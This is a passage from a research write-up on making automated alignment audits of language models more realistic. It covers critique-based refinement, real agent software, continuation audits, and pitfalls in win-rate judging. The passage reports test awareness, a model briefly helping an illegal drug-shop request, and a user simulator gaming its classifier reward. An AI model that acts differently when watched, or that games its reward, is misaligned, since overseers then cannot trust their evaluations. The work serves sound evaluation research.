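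The researchers ran the method on 149 seeds and four targets. They measured the win rate against 40 real conversations, half from WildChat and half from coding sessions, with the target model as the judge:

| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

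Most of the gain came from the critiques. In a separate comparison on Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of critique on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%. Choosing the best of up to eight drafts without rewriting them barely raised it, since selection is limited to what the auditor already produces and gives the auditor no guidance on what to change.

#### What the audits lost

An audit can become more realistic because it no longer tests what it was meant to test. To check for this, two models scored how faithfully each audit followed its seed, from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other targets. GPT-5.5's critiques caused the drop. Only about 9% of them mentioned the seed's specific purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and using Opus 4.8 as the critic recovered most of the loss on ten badly affected seeds. The gains in realism persisted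 on seeds that the audits still followed closely.

Realism also changed what the audits found. In one seed, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. This was explicit in the ordinary audit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request. In the refined audit, the system prompt read like one for normal shop software, and the user wrote like a customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then stopped itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions. Across all seeds, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5.

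#### The human check

Copies of the target act as critic, selector and final judge, so the method could be learning only that model's preferences. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on coding audits by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. The improvement remained, although the win rates changed. The researchers did not compare the win rate with human judgement.

They did compare model scores with human ratings on a different measure, whether the target says that it is in a test. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts for this from 1 to 10. Petri normally has a model score about 40 kinds of behaviour in a single call. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.763 with the human ratings when it did that, and 0.815 when it answered only the question about tests. Asking only that question also reduced its tendency to score too low from 1.02 points to 0.15.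 The difference in correlation is small enough to be chance with 65 transcripts, but GPT-5.4's correlation also rose, from 0.162 to 0.247. GPT-5.4 was still far too poor a judge to use.

This check is weaker than the test recommended for the planner's judge. The rater saw the models' scores and explanations while rating, which could have biased the ratings towards the models' scores. At least one model had also flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the check can't measure how often all the models miss a target's suspicion.

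The ratings do give some support to the method itself. The rater did not know which audits were refined, except for eight rated before blinding began. In 31 of 52 pairs of audits, the target showed less awareness of the test in the refined version, and in 4 it showed more. If no model flagged an audit, the comparison treats it as free of suspicion.

#### Using the real software

The paper's other method, DISH, changes the environment instead of the auditor's writing. It runs the target inside software that coding agents use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the system prompt and tools are real. The auditor still invents the user's messages and the tool results. On coding seeds, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, and adding critiques raised the win rate further for every target.

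To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, the researchers also had the auditor recreate 50 real coding sessions, each from its first message. Neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The judge could usually spot an invented environment even when the task was real.

### The fragility of the win rate

The order of the two transcripts can matter as much as their content. In a small experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compared ten audits with ten real conversations. Sonnet's win rates were 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it read the audit second. For Opus, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

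Showing each pair in both orders, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did, makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't remove the inflation. Suppose that in 40% of pairs a judge picks whichever transcript comes second, and in the rest it picks correctly. The audit wins 40% of the time when it is second and never when it is first, so its average win rate is 20%, entirely because of the order in which the transcripts were shown.

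The same two models also rated each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the models compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, Sonnet gave the audits win rates of 28% to 45% and Opus gave them 4.4% to 7%. Ten audits of two kinds are too few to estimate how large the inflation usually is. Single ratings also have faults, and Kissane and colleagues chose pairs partly because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests when it rated transcripts alone.

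Win rates can also contradict each other. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated real sessions with Opus 4.7 as the target, the judge chose ordinary audits over the real session 15.8% of the time and DISH audits over the real session 13.6% of the time, so the ordinary audits seem slightly more realistic. But when it compared the two kinds of audit directly, the judge preferred the DISH audits 59.2% of the time. Training on preference pairs usually assumes that each item has a single underlying score, and no set of scores can reproduce both results.

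### Audits that continue real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start with a real coding session from a public dataset, so they don't have to invent most of the conversation. A model chooses a natural place to cut the session, and the auditor continues from there for at most three exchanges, steering towards a situation that might tempt the target. For example, the target's password fails while a colleague's is in a nearby file.

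For 90 of these audits, the win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they continued. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.040 to +0.015. Audits that the same auditor built from scratch had a win rate of 0.29. Here, the judge's verdicts served only to measure realism.

The 0.43 is a useful reference point because it is the win rate this judge gives genuine sessions, so nobody has to assume that a realistic audit should reach exactly 50%. But the 90 audits continue only ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in win rate was between sessions. They therefore estimate the average win rate about as precisely as 11 unrelated audits would.

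The judge read the real beginning along with the invented ending, so much of what it judged was genuine. A similar win rate therefore doesn't show that the auditor's own turns would pass as real on their own. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the auditor and the judge, so it may have overlooked faults in its own writing.

A second measure gave a similar result. A scan of all 900 audits that Lim and Neo ran found five in which the target might have suspected a test and none in which it said so outright. The same scan flagged one of 100 real sessions. The tradeoff was again a weaker test, because in some audits the target never came across the colleague's password.

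OpenAI has built evaluations from its own users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that three measures of GPT-5.2's test awareness on these evaluations were all within 2.6 times their rates in real use. Signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use.

### What to check before training on this signal

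None of these studies successfully trained an auditor on a realism judge, but three others trained models to play ordinary users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found prompted judges unreliable for this purpose. The researchers rewarded their generator for fooling a small classifier trained to tell real users' messages from generated ones. Against a fixed classifier, the generator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps, using half new output and half old. *DIAL* (2025) describes a similar system, but trains each new classifier only on the latest generator's output. Keeping some old output should make it harder for the generator to return to an earlier way of fooling the classifier.

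Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did train on a prompted judge. It compared a generated reply with the real user's and gave a score from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward was

(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 exists because, in early runs, the generator learned to produce replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones. In a test with 360 people, participants took the generated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chats (±5 points) and 50% of the time on Reddit. The 57% is a success for the method, but since a perfect imitation would score 50%, it also suggests that the generator may still have overshot.

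Anyone who wants to train an auditor this way should first test the judge on real conversations. If real but harmful conversations win only 20% of their comparisons, an audit on a harmful subject should also aim for 20%. Training toward 50% would teach the auditor to avoid harmful subjects. The judge should also evaluate every pair in both orders, and each transcript alone.

Nobody has yet compared the win rate with human judgement, so people need to judge some of the same pairs. But human agreement is only part of the standard, because an audit has to look real to a language model, not a person. A more direct test is whether the target model behaves the same way in an audit as in a matching real session.

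The reward also has to depend on whether the audit still tests what its seed describes. Gul and colleagues similarly rewarded their simulated users for stating everything they wanted from the assistant. For audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues had no human labels for faithfulness to the seed, so people would first have to check the models that score it.

Petri's way of handling missing verdicts would be dangerous in training. It accepts a turn when the classifier gives no valid score, and Meridian Labs extended this rule to refusals. This keeps a long run from crashing, but whether a judge refuses depends on the content. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked Opus 5 to rate the auditors' behaviour, it declined 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks. If a refusal counted as acceptance, the auditor could earn rewards by writing something so alarming that the judge refused to rate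 it. A turn that the judge refuses to rate should instead earn no reward or go to another judge.

The supply of real conversations also matters, because the win rates above come from sets of at most 50, and an auditor in training could learn the peculiarities of so small a set. Even selection without training causes some of this overfitting. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic of several branches of each Sonnet 4.6 audit, the chosen branches had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to pick them but 17.6% on others. Ordinary audits had a win rate of 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain disappeared on the other comparisons. The result of training therefore has to be measured on transcripts that weren't used for training.

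Finally, the signal may be too sparse to learn from at first. GPT-5.5's audits start with a 1% win rate. If every audit had that chance of winning a single comparison, 92% of groups of eight would contain no winner (0.99⁸) and provide no learning signal for GRPO. Real deployment resources or continued sessions could raise the starting rate. Averaging many comparisons per audit would also help, but comparing each audit with 40 real transcripts in both orders takes 80 judge calls, each containing two long conversations.
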